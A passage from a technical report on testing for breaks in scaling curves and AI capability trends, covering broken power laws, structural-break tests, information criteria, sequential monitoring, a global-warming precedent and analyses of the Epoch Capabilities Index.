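### When few runs lie past the break

The parameters of a break can offset one another. In the invented example below, a laboratory's largest run uses a million times the compute of its smallest. All four laws follow the same line before the break, with a slope of 0.05. The last five columns give the loss as a percentage above that line at three compute levels the laboratory has reached and two it hasn't.

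| Break point | Sharpness | Slope after | 10⁵ | 10^5.5 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | Sharp | 0.025 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 12.2 | 18.9 |
| 10^4.8 | Sharp | 0.031 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
| 10^5.25 | Sharp | 0.015 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 24.8 |
| 10^5.45 | f = 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 19.5 | 34.1 |

At the three measured levels, the last three laws all stay within 0.9% of the first. With 1% noise and one run at each level, they would be at most about 1.2 standard errors from it, even if the analyst knew the old line exactly. Yet their slopes after the break range from 0.031, a fall of 38%, to zero, where the loss stops improving. A later break needs a larger change of slope to reach the same loss at the top of the range. With a smoother break, the change can be even larger, because much of it happens beyond the range.

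The sharpness f is often not worth estimating. On a curve whose slope halves from 0.05 to 0.025, rounding a sharp corner to f = 0.25 changes the loss by at most 0.4%. With so few runs, it is better to fix f at one small and one large value and report the change of slope for each.

### Tests of extrapolation

The main evidence for the broken law comes from a public benchmark of scaling curves, 72 for image classifiers and 20 for language tasks. Caballero and colleagues fitted their law to the results from smaller training sets and used it to predict those from larger ones. They compared it with a plain power law, a power law with a floor, and two formulas that also allow for a flat start, where models do no better than guessing. The broken law had the lowest error on 50 of the image curves and 15 of the language curves, compared with 10 and 2 for the runner-up.

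Some of the gains were large. For one image model on ImageNet, the power law with a floor missed the held-out results by about 13% and the broken law by 0.7%. There was much less room for improvement on the benchmark's five language-model loss curves, and nearly all of the improvement came from adding the floor. The plain power law missed by 0.6% to 1.7%, the power law with a floor by 0.03% to 0.17%, and the broken law by 0.04% to 0.10%.

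The broken law also had clear failures. On one set of results for Caltech101, another image dataset, its error was 19%, compared with 8% for a plain power law. Judging by eye, Caballero and colleagues suspect that the fitted points ended near or before a break, and that there were too few of them to distinguish a break from noise.

A later version of the paper adds a test in which a curve fitted to OpenAI's small runs accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a set of code, although GPT-4 used more than 100,000 times as much compute as any of those runs. But the test covered only one held-out model, and OpenAI had already published GPT-4's result.

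### Predicting a break before it is reached

Caballero and colleagues tested the limits of prediction by training a small model to add four-digit numbers. Its error starts to fall much faster once the training set reaches about 415 examples. They averaged each point over more than a thousand seeds, which removes almost all the noise. Even so, they could predict the rest of the curve only when the fit extended to training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed points up to 415, almost exactly at the break.

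From this they conclude that no known method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. The 2026 paper reaches the same conclusion for several inputs. On a task where the loss doesn't visibly improve for the first few hundred training steps, its law predicted progress only from points close enough to each break.

A smooth break changes the loss before the break point, but usually only slightly. Suppose the slope halves from 0.05 to 0.025 with f = 0.5, so most of the change happens over about a decade of compute. Half a decade of compute before the break point, the loss is 0.12% above the old line. That is less than the 0.2% seed noise of a careful ladder, and a fit could absorb it with a slightly different slope or floor.

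### The objection that it fits anything

With enough segments, a broken power law can follow any smooth curve, even one without real breaks. Caballero and colleagues conceded this in their first paper and proved a general version in 2026. On logarithmic axes, the law without its floor is a neural network with one hidden unit per break. By a standard theorem, such networks can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as desired, given enough units.

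A broken power law with only one break can exactly match a power law with a floor. The 2026 paper shows that the sum of two power laws is a broken power law with one break, and a floor is a power law with an exponent of zero. The example from the previous section, 1.7 + (C/10²¹)^(−0.15), can therefore be written as a broken law without a floor. Its break is at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, its slope falls from 0.15 to zero, and f is 6.7, which spreads 80% of the change over nearly 13 decades. The two formulas describe the same curve, so no amount of data can distinguish them. An analyst who reports a break should also report its sharpness, because a very large f may only mean that the loss has a floor.

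Caballero and colleagues reply that their law also extrapolates well, usually with few breaks. This is good evidence against overfitting, since a curve that merely followed the noise would tend to fail on held-out points. It is much weaker evidence that the law can predict whether a trend will bend. In the paper's plots, the fitted points normally include the region around a break, so the task is to locate that break and extend the segment after it. Success shows that the new slope tends to last over the range tested. It is little help in judging how often another break follows, or whether the formula would have predicted the first break from the points before it. The addition experiment tested such a prediction directly, and the prediction failed.

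The form of the law also matters more than its flexibility. In 2026, Caballero and colleagues compared their extended law with two simpler versions that can approximate the same curves with enough breaks. On held-out losses from the original Chinchilla runs, the error was 0.4% for the extended law, 0.4% and 1.0% for the simpler versions, and 1.7% for Chinchilla's own formula.

### Independent tests on language models

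Lee and colleagues fitted the broken law to 192 curves of language-model loss or perplexity against the number of training tokens, taken from the collection of Choshen and colleagues. Its average error was 10%, the worst of the five formulas they fitted. A plain power law averaged 7.3%, and the best formula, which has a floor and a flat start, averaged 4.1%. On the image benchmark, the broken law and that formula had nearly equal errors of 4.1% and 4.2%. These results may differ from the developers' because instructions for choosing breaks are missing, but other users face the same problem.

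The broken power law also did poorly on benchmark scores. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, used loss to predict accuracy on 66 tasks. They supplied each model's true future loss to both the broken power law and a logistic curve, so neither had to forecast it. Both had errors about four times as high on new model families as on new seeds of familiar ones. The logistic curve did better on six of the ten results they list separately, and the broken power law did better on four. A relation between loss and accuracy that holds for one family may therefore seem to break when a different family is added to the plot.

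*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) reports more success with a one-break law, which it uses to measure where a language model's loss starts to fall more slowly during training. It describes this slowdown as reliably measurable, but getting stable fits required smoothing the loss curves and fixing the floor at zero. The measured slowdown may still be useful for comparing models, but part of it could be the loss approaching a floor above zero.

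### A Bayesian forecast

A single fitted curve does not show the uncertainty in the example with four laws. A Bayesian method gives a range of possible continuations, each weighted by how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand (the prior). Lee and colleagues do this with a prior-data fitted network, a neural network trained on artificial curves to make forecasts.

They generated 1.6 million curves of three types: some fall without a break, some fall throughout but have one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. They added noise, gave the network the first part of each curve, and trained it to assign probabilities to the later values. The trained network forecasts a real curve in one pass, without a separate search for the number of breaks.

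The table shows average prediction errors on real curves. LC-PFN is an earlier network of the same kind, built for learning curves in general. A few fits of the power law with a floor failed on the 192 curves, and the average excludes them.

| Curves | Power law with floor | Floor and flat start | Broken power law | LC-PFN | New network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 image classification | 8.2% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
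| 44 language, including small GPT models | 3.7% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| 192 language-model training | 5.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 16 double descent | 11.4% | 9.1% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 3.4% |

The new network had the lowest average error in every group, but on the 192 training curves it barely beat LC-PFN. Lee and colleagues also compared it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that samples many plausible sets of parameters for a formula. For the broken law on the image curves, the average of these samples had an error of 6.5%, higher than that of the single best fit.

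The network's probabilities were better than those of the rival methods on most groups of curves, but still far from exact. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and how often the true value fell within the range predicted at that confidence. The network scored 0.06 on the 192 training curves, which by this definition means a typical gap of about 25 percentage points.

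Much of the forecast comes from the prior. Lee and colleagues adjusted its settings by hand until the artificial curves looked like real ones from various fields. When they removed breaks and rising segments from the artificial curves, the error on double descent rose from 3.3% to 7.1%. On the 44 language curves, the error fell from 1.9% to 1.5%, probably because those curves are simple and allowing for more complex shapes made the forecasts less accurate.

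The prior also excludes new breaks after a falling segment. In training, when the visible part of a curve ended on a falling segment, that segment always continued to the end. When it ended on a rising segment, the curve always turned down later. Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded new breaks in the falling case because almost anything could happen after one, and allowing for that would make the forecasts too vague. The network's intervals for a falling loss curve are therefore conditional on no new break, and a narrow interval is no evidence that the trend will continue.

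A forecast that allows for new breaks needs an assumption about how often they occur. If breaks occur at random, on average once every ten decades (factors of ten) of compute, the chance of at least one in the next two decades is 18%. If they occur on average once every three decades, it is 49%. One or two known breaks in a curve are too few to show which rate is right, so the forecaster has to take the rate from other curves or choose it.

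## Testing for a break when its position is unknown

A broken line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a broken line whose change of slope is zero. The analyst has to test whether the improvement in fit is larger than noise alone would produce, and how much noise would produce depends on how the analyst chose the break point.

Suppose we fit eight evenly spaced runs first with a straight line and then with a line that has one bend. The residual sum of squares (RSS, the sum of the squared vertical distances from the fitted curve) is 1.00 for the straight line and 0.40 for the bent one.

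### A break point fixed in advance

If the analyst chose the break point before seeing the results, an ordinary F-test is enough. Economists call it the Chow test, after Gregory Chow. It compares the improvement in fit with the noise that remains:

F = [(RSS of the line − RSS of the broken line)/q] / [RSS of the broken line/(n − k)]

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of coefficients in the broken line, and q is the number of those coefficients that the straight line lacks. A bend at a known position adds only the change of slope, so q is 1 and k is 3. In the example, F = 0.60/(0.40/5) = 7.5. This exceeds the 5% threshold of 6.6 (P = 0.041), so the bend is significant at the 5% level.

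*Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) calls this a partial break, in which some coefficients change and others stay the same. In a full break, both level and slope change. If the RSS of 0.40 had come from two separate lines, q would be 2, k would be 4, and F would be only 3.0, below the threshold of 6.9.

The position has to come from something other than the curve being tested, such as the date a laboratory changed its data. An analyst who notices a kink in the plot and then tests for a break there has already searched the curve for the position.

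### A break point found by searching

A search tries many break positions and keeps the one with the best fit. Trying more positions makes it more likely that noise will resemble a bend at one of them, so the largest F often exceeds 6.6 even when the true curve is straight. With eight evenly spaced points, a search can raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 20%.

The sup-F test takes the largest F over all permitted break positions and compares it with the distribution of that maximum. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, explains that ordinary F tables don't apply because the break point is a parameter only if there is a break. If there is no break, the estimated position has no true value to approach. Andrews derived the maximum's distribution for large samples.

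Davies' test handles the same problem with an upper limit on the corrected P value. The limit is the ordinary P value plus a term that grows with the range of positions searched. For eight evenly spaced points with independent normal noise of unknown size, it works out as

corrected P ≤ ordinary P + 0.81 × (RSS of the broken line/RSS of the straight line)²

The 0.81 depends on the spacing of the runs and the permitted positions of the bend, here anywhere from the second run to the seventh. In the example, the limit is 0.041 + 0.81 × 0.40², or 0.17. If there were no bend, a search would produce an improvement this large up to about one time in six, and the bend is not significant. To be significant at the 5% level, it would need an F of about 17, which means an RSS of about 0.23 instead of 0.40.

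Restricting the search lowers the threshold. If at least three runs must fall on each side of the break, the 0.81 falls to 0.43 and the threshold to about 13. Trying three positions in turn is also a search, and the simplest correction, multiplying the P value by three, gives 0.12.

Much of the difficulty comes from having to estimate the noise from the same eight points. Suppose repeated training runs had shown that the variance was 0.08, the value the broken line implies. The test would then divide the improvement of 0.60 by 0.08, which again gives 7.5, but the threshold for a searched break would be only about 6.2, so the improvement would be significant, with a P value of at most 0.025. Measuring seed noise separately can therefore help detect a break in a small ladder more than any choice of test.

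Segmented regression, a method by the statistician Vito Muggeo, quickly estimates the position of a break. It starts from a guess, fits a line that may both jump and bend there, uses the size of the jump to move the guess, and repeats until the jump disappears. The ordinary P value for the change of slope doesn't account for this search, so the analyst also needs Davies' test or a simulation to check whether the break is real.

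### Simulating the threshold

For a small data set, the most reliable threshold comes from simulation:

1. Keep the compute values of the real runs and decide which break points the search may consider.
2. Generate artificial results from a straight line plus random noise.
3. Run the full search on them and record the largest F.
4. Repeat at least 10,000 times. The value that 5% of the maxima exceed is the threshold, and the share at or above the observed F is the P value.

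If the noise is independent, normal and constant in size, neither its size nor the slope of the line affects the result, so the second step can use any line. With 10,000 repetitions, the estimated false alarm rate has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points. If the rival explanation is a power law with a floor, the artificial data should come from the fitted version of that law, and the third step should compare a power law with a floor to a broken power law.

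A permutation test uses the data's own residuals instead of normal noise. The analyst fits the straight line, shuffles the residuals among the runs, adds them back to the line and repeats the search. Joinpoint, a program that cancer researchers use to find changes in disease trends, starts with the fewest breaks and adds more only if they are significant in a permutation test, according to CDC's *Joinpoint trend analysis software*. Shuffling is valid only if any residual could have occurred at any run, which isn't the case when small models are noisier than large ones.

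A wild bootstrap avoids that assumption by keeping each residual with its own run and changing its sign at random. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, recommend it because Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the noise changes size or the explanatory variables change slowly. Boldea, Cornea-Madeira and Hall (2017), in *Bootstrapping Structural Change Tests*, proved that several bootstraps of this kind give the right threshold in large samples, but that proof gives little assurance with only eight residuals.

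### What published thresholds assume

Published thresholds make it unnecessary to run a simulation, but most assume large samples, and many also assume that the horizontal variable has no trend. Log compute rises steadily along a training ladder, so it has a trend. According to Doornik (2022), in *Testing for Breaks in Trends with an Application to Fertility*, the theory behind the widely used tests of Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron excludes variables with a trend.

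Doornik measured the effect with 1,000 points and a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Using Bai and Perron's table, the test was too strict for a line that could bend but not jump, with a false alarm rate of 1.5%. For a trend that could jump but not bend, the rate was 12.7%. Their standard search algorithm also fails for a bend without a jump, because it lets the intercept change along with the slope. An analyst who asks the software for a bend alone could therefore get the best break point for a model that also allows a jump.

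Doornik provides a formula for thresholds that covers a bend in a trend. The table below uses it for 60 and 100 points, where the search leaves out 10% of the points at each end. He fitted the formula to simulations with at least 60 points, so it shouldn't be used for eight. The values for eight points come from Davies' limit, and a simulation would give slightly lower ones.

| Points and permitted positions | Threshold, break fixed in advance | Threshold, break searched |
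|---|---|---|
| 8, from the second point to the seventh | 6.6 | about 17 |
| 8, at least three points at each end | 6.6 | about 13 |
| 60, middle 80% | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 100, middle 80% | 3.9 | 7.1 |

Even established tables can be wrong. In a corrigendum, Andrews (2003) reported that some of his thresholds for models with eight changing coefficients had been too small. With a common search range, the nominal 5% test gave false alarms 8.4% of the time.

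Alternatives to taking the largest F include averaging the statistic over all positions. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics program, tests based on the maximum have much less power than these alternatives. By contrast, Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend either the maximum or an exponentially weighted average, and consider the plain average inferior. The plain average is designed to detect small changes, while their comparison uses a different measure of efficiency. For a ladder of eight runs, this choice matters less than using the correct threshold.

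### More than one break

A test for one break can miss two that cancel out, such as a slowdown followed by a return to the old slope. Casini and Perron recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit, then working out how many there are. A procedure that adds breaks one at a time can stop too early. When the data have a trend, a search for one break may also choose a wrong position if there are two.

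The National Cancer Institute in the United States limits the number of breaks by the number of data points in its *Cancer Trends Progress Report*:

| Data points | Most breaks allowed |
|---|---|
| 2–6 | Joinpoint not used |
| 7–11 | 1 |
| 12–16 | 2 |
| 17–21 | 3 |
| 22–26 | 4 |
| 27 or more | 5 |

Each segment must also contain at least three points, and the program's default settings require at least four in a segment between two breaks. These rules prevent absurd fits but don't guarantee enough power to detect a real bend. Eight points are enough to test for one break under these rules, but searching for its position raises the threshold from 6.6 to about 17, so a bend must be roughly 50% larger to be detected as often as one at a known position.

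### Why BIC and AICc disagree

Information criteria compare models without a P value. Each adds a penalty for extra parameters to a measure of misfit, and the model with the lower total wins. If p is the number of parameters, including the noise variance,

BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + p·ln(n)

AICc = n·ln(RSS/n) + 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

The straight line has three parameters (intercept, slope and noise variance). A searched break adds two, its position and the change of slope.

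| | Straight line | Broken line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfit, relative to the line | 0 | −7.3 | −7.3 |
| BIC penalty | 6.2 | 10.4 | +4.2 |
| AICc penalty | 12 | 40 | +28 |

BIC therefore prefers the break by about 3 points, while AICc prefers the line by about 21.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the last term of AICc, which corrects for small samples. The correction is needed because a model with almost as many parameters as data points can fit the noise. The term's denominator, n − p − 1, is 4 for the line but only 2 for the broken line, and the term rises from 6 to 30. BIC relies on a large-sample approximation and has no such term, and at n = 8 each extra parameter adds only 2.1 to the score. If the broken line reduced the RSS by the same proportion with more data, the two models would tie on AICc at 12 points, and the broken line would score better on both criteria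 at 13.

We can also calculate how small the broken line's RSS must be for each rule to accept a break, and how often it would be that small by chance if the true curve were straight.

| Rule | RSS needed (straight line = 1.00) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| BIC, searched break | 0.59 | roughly one in three |
| F-test, break fixed in advance | 0.43 | 5% |
| F-test, searched break | about 0.23 | 5% |
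| AICc, searched break | 0.03 | less than 0.1% |

At this sample size, BIC selects far too many breaks and AICc selects almost none. Neither criterion is designed to hold the false alarm rate fixed, so a break that BIC selects from a handful of points is weak evidence of a bend and still needs a test. If AICc selects the straight line, that is equally weak evidence against a bend, because the broken line would have had to reduce the RSS by 97% to be selected.

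The parameter count also has to include the break's position. Omitting it would make the broken line's AICc only 2 points higher than the straight line's, instead of 21.

### Correlated noise

All of these thresholds assume independent errors. If a point above the curve tends to be followed by another, noise produces long runs on one side, which a bent line can easily fit. Doornik simulated 100 points around a straight trend and tested for a bend at an unknown position, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The second column gives the results of the uncorrected sup-F test. The third gives the results of his own test, which adjusts for the correlation and also looks for a break in the changes from one point to the next.

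| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Uncorrected | Doornik's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 6.0% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 3.1% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 11% |

Noise should be nearly independent across training runs with different seeds, but it is correlated across checkpoints from one run, successive models from one developer, and daily values of a running best score. No correction for this works well with eight points, because an estimated correlation would have a standard error of about 0.35. It is safer to simulate noise with several plausible correlations and check whether the bend remains significant.

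A change in the variance of the noise within the sample can also cause false alarms, and Casini and Perron warn that the distortion can be severe. The variance might change when a plot combines one laboratory's scaling ladder with models from many developers.

### Jumps that look like bends

A continuous fit will turn a level shift into a bend. Suppose a change in data makes the last two of eight runs worse by the same amount, with no change in slope and no noise. The best bent line still removes 74% of the RSS that a straight line leaves, which gives an F of about 14, twice the pre-set threshold.

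The analyst can fix this by adding a term for the jump, as in the epidemiologists' equation at the start of the report, although this takes many more runs near the top of the range. A continuous fit is reasonable if every model in the ladder uses the same recipe. If the recipes differ, the analyst should report the fits with and without a jump.

### Testing again after every release

Commentators tend to look for a bend whenever a new model appears. Even if each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each new test. In the textbook case, an analyst who tests the average of all the data so far after each of ten equal batches gets at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

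Sequential monitoring sets one false alarm rate for the whole series of looks. A common method is the CUSUM, or cumulative sum. The analyst fixes the old curve, and for each new model computes z, the miss divided by its standard deviation. To watch for a slowdown, z is positive when the loss is higher than predicted, and the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

A second total, with the sign of z reversed, is used to detect a speed-up. Small misses cancel out or fall within the 0.5 allowance, while repeated misses in one direction accumulate. Setting the alarm threshold at S = 5 gives one false alarm per 465 points on average, or about a 4% chance of one over 20 releases.

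Suppose the slope halves from 0.05, models scatter by 3.5% of the loss, and each new model uses a tenth of a decade more compute than the last. On average, the first model past the break is 0.16 standard deviations above the old line, and the tenth is 1.6 above it. The CUSUM would typically detect the break around the tenth or eleventh model, about a decade of compute after it occurs.

This calculation treats the old curve as exact. If its slope is slightly wrong, all the later misses will drift in one direction, so the analyst should also simulate errors in the old curve when setting the alarm level. Casini and Perron warn that CUSUM-type tests can lose power as a break gets larger, so sup-F is a better choice for a single test of data already collected.

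### How well the data locate the break

A significant bend may still have a very uncertain position. To find a 95% confidence interval for the break point, the analyst refits the broken line at every possible position and keeps those where the fit is not significantly worse than the best one. In the eight-point example, the interval includes every position with an RSS of up to 0.40 × (1 + 7.7/4), or 1.17. Even a straight line has an RSS of only 1.00, so no position is excluded. If the noise variance were known to be 0.08, the limit would fall to 0.71, which might exclude some positions.

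For evenly spaced runs with a clear bend in the middle of the range, the standard error of the break point, in decades, is roughly

4σ/(δ√n)

where δ is the change of slope per decade. If a slope of 0.05 halves, eight runs with 1% noise locate the break to within a standard error of 0.25 decades. With 3.5% noise the standard error is 0.86 decades, so the 95% interval is much wider than the 1.4 decades that separate the smallest and largest frontier models in the earlier example.

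Standard formulas can overstate how precisely a break has been located. Casini and Perron report that a widely used confidence interval contains the true break too rarely when the break is small. A rival method is more accurate, but its intervals sometimes cover the whole sample. In the National Cancer Institute's Joinpoint software, the older intervals were too wide in some situations, so the institute replaced them with ones based on simulation.

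### Confidence intervals for the slope ratio

The slope ratio, the new slope divided by the old one, needs its own interval because both slopes contain errors. Fieller's method keeps every ratio r for which (new slope − r × old slope) is not significantly different from zero. If two separate lines have slopes of 1.0 and 2.0, each with a standard error of 0.3, the estimated ratio is 2.0 and its 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 5.0. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it because a small error in the old slope can make the ratio very large. If the old slope is not significantly different from zero, the interval has no finite upper limit.

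Fieller's method assumes the break point is known. If the analyst searched for it, they can get a better interval by generating many artificial data sets from the fitted broken line, repeating the search on each, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting ratios. Searching also tends to exaggerate the change in slope, because it picks the position where the noise adds to the bend.

### Bayesian models and out-of-sample prediction

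A Bayesian changepoint model needs priors for whether there is a break, where it lies and how much the slope changes. It might give a 60% chance of a bend, with that probability spread over several positions. Averaging the evidence over positions also accounts for the search for the best one, since most positions fit poorly and lower the average.

The Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under the other. A difference in BIC gives a rough estimate of it, and the 3.2 points in the example correspond to a factor of about 5 in favor of a break. If the analyst had given a bend a 50% chance before seeing the data, that factor would raise it to 83%, but a 10% chance would rise only to 35%. With eight points, the approximation is poor and the result depends heavily on the prior, including how large a change of slope the analyst considered plausible.

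Bayes factors have an advantage when an analyst retests the curve as new AI models arrive. If the no-break model is correct, the chance that a properly computed Bayes factor in favor of a break ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks.

Another approach is to check which curve predicts new data better instead of testing for a break, as Epoch AI did for trends in AI capabilities. But this comparison doesn't give a false alarm rate, and with only a few runs, one missed prediction is weak evidence. When a line fitted to seven evenly spaced runs predicts the eighth, the miss must exceed 3.4 times the estimated σ to fall outside the 95% prediction interval.

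### A precedent from global warming

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about whether global warming sped up recently. The record has one noisy point per year, the suspected change is near the end, and people began looking for it after seeing unusually hot years. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, tested four temperature records that ran to 2023. Using continuous fits, they found a break between 1967 and 1973 in each record and none later.

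They then examined the years since 1970 in HadCRUT, one of the four records. The largest change was in 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53%, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. The change was 1.53 standard errors from zero, below the threshold of 2.01 for a year fixed in advance. To account for having searched for the year, they simulated 100,000 series without a break, using the record's own trend, noise and autocorrelation, and left out 10% of the years at each end. This raised the threshold to 3.11. Davies' method gives a threshold of only about 2.7 for independent noise, so the rest of the increase probably comes from having to estimate the autocorrelation.

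When the researchers fitted a model that allowed jumps and ignored autocorrelation, they found several breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. That model was invalid because its residuals were strongly correlated.

Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that the warming rate after 2012 would have had to double before the record could show a significant change, and they did not conclude that the rate had stayed constant. For a break in 2010, the necessary increase was 84% with data to 2024, but would fall to 58% by 2030 and 39% by 2040. Increases of these sizes would only just bring the estimate to the significance threshold, so the test would detect them only about half the time.

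They also fitted the trend without 2023 and predicted that year's temperature. In all four records, the actual temperature was above the 99th percentile of the prediction. The year was very unusual, but one point could not establish a new slope.

In March 2026, Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the test on five records in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*. Adding the 2024 data did not make the change significant. After they estimated and removed the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun, they found a break in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in every record. Without the 2023 and 2024 data, confidence still reached 95% in two of the five. Most of the gain came from reducing σ, which can help more than waiting for a few extra points.

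In their second test, Foster and Rahmstorf fitted a smooth quadratic curve and again rejected a straight line. The quadratic gave a current warming rate of 0.25°C to 0.29°C per decade, but the broken line gave 0.34°C to 0.42°C. They point out that the two models can't both be right, and that a significant result rules out only the straight line.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but notes that the tests ignore uncertainty in the correction for natural variability. Robert Lund, one of the statisticians behind the 2024 study, told Live Science that he was still less sure of an acceleration. Lenssen's objection also applies to adjusting benchmark scores for differences in harness or recipe. The adjustment can reduce the noise enough to reveal a bend, but the simulation that sets the threshold should include the adjustment's error.

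## Bends reported in public capability trends

Most public claims that AI progress has sped up or stalled rest on capability scores plotted against release date. Two such series cover enough years to test for a bend: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Both appear to bend upward in 2024.

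### How the ECI is built

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because weak models all score near 0% on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A least-squares fit estimates all the values at once, in their case from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through models that took both.

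Only the difference between C and D matters, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. The published ECI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Different anchors would change the points gained per year but not the ratio between two slopes. Anthropic has an internal version of the index that includes its unreleased models.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a bend in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a record, tried 5,000 break dates, and fitted two lines that met at each date. The best fit had a break at 8 April 2024. Epoch AI calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling the data with replacement and repeating the fit.

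| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

BIC favored the broken line by 3.4 points and AIC by 5.2, though AICc would cut the AIC margin to about 1.6. The broken line leaves 58% of the straight line's residual sum of squares, which gives an F of 10. With Davies' correction for the breakpoint search, P is about 0.04, so the bend is just significant at the 5% level if the noise is independent and equally large throughout.

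The noise varied over time. Four of the 17 records date from the winter of 2021–22, when the best score rose from 104 to 119 in just over three months. Few benchmarks cover those models, and Epoch AI warns against relying on the exact scores from before 2023. For example, the interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122.

Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change much without these early models. But without them, GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the only record model from before February 2024. A line through the 12 later records rises by 16 points a year, and extending it backward puts the frontier of March 2023 about 14 points below GPT-4. That gap is far too large to be ordinary scatter, but a bend, a jump or an exceptionally good GPT-4 could each explain it. Only the uncertain early scores favor a bend. GPT-3.5, released a year before GPT-4, scored 7 points lower, which fits a slower trend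 in those years.

### Since September 2024

In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and the 13 that have set records since then follow a straight line with a slope of 14 points a year. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the 10 record-setters among non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

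The figure of 6 depends heavily on GPT-4. The next non-reasoning record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later and scored only 0.3 points more. Without GPT-4, the nine models gain about 11 points a year. Non-reasoning models were therefore already improving quickly in 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, so reasoning may explain only part of the speed-up.

The line for reasoning models shows no clear bend of its own. Fitting one at October 2025 gives slopes of 12.5 points a year before it and 17 after, with an F of 4.0. The threshold for F is 5.0 if the date was fixed in advance, and higher if it was found by searching. However, the test would detect a change in the middle of this series four times in five only if the change were about 7 points a year, half the slope. The data are compatible with both steady progress since 2024 and a further speed-up of a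 third.

The scores show no sign of a slowdown either. No model in the data had beaten the 162.5 points that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026, but that record was less than three months old, and o1's record from December 2024 lasted three and a half months.

### Can the index give an early warning?

Ho and colleagues also tested how soon this method would detect a new acceleration. They simulated models whose capabilities improved in a straight line and then sped up, gave them scores on artificial benchmarks, and estimated their capabilities from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one break to the estimates for the best models, letting the data determine the break date. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it exceeded a threshold.

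When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models accelerated. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

In data with no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there were a 10% chance that progress had doubled in speed, an alarm would raise that chance only to 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it as a monitoring tool that flags cases for further investigation. Their online summary includes the figure of two to three months but doesn't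 mention the false alarms.

The decision rule probably causes much of the problem. It compares the slope ratio with a fixed number, however uncertain the ratio is. When the search puts the break near the end of the series, the second slope depends on only a few models, and noise can easily double it. This might also explain why larger accelerations were not detected much sooner. Setting the threshold using simulated data without a break would lower the false alarm rate to 5%, but detection would take longer.

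Applied to real data, the method found a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. This was just below the method's threshold of 2, so the break did not count as a detected acceleration.

### Eight curves on four metrics

A broken line can fit the data better than a straight one even if the true trend is a smooth curve. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI therefore compared eight curves by how well they predicted the scores of later models. It used four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time since the first model.

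| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break, chosen by BIC |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

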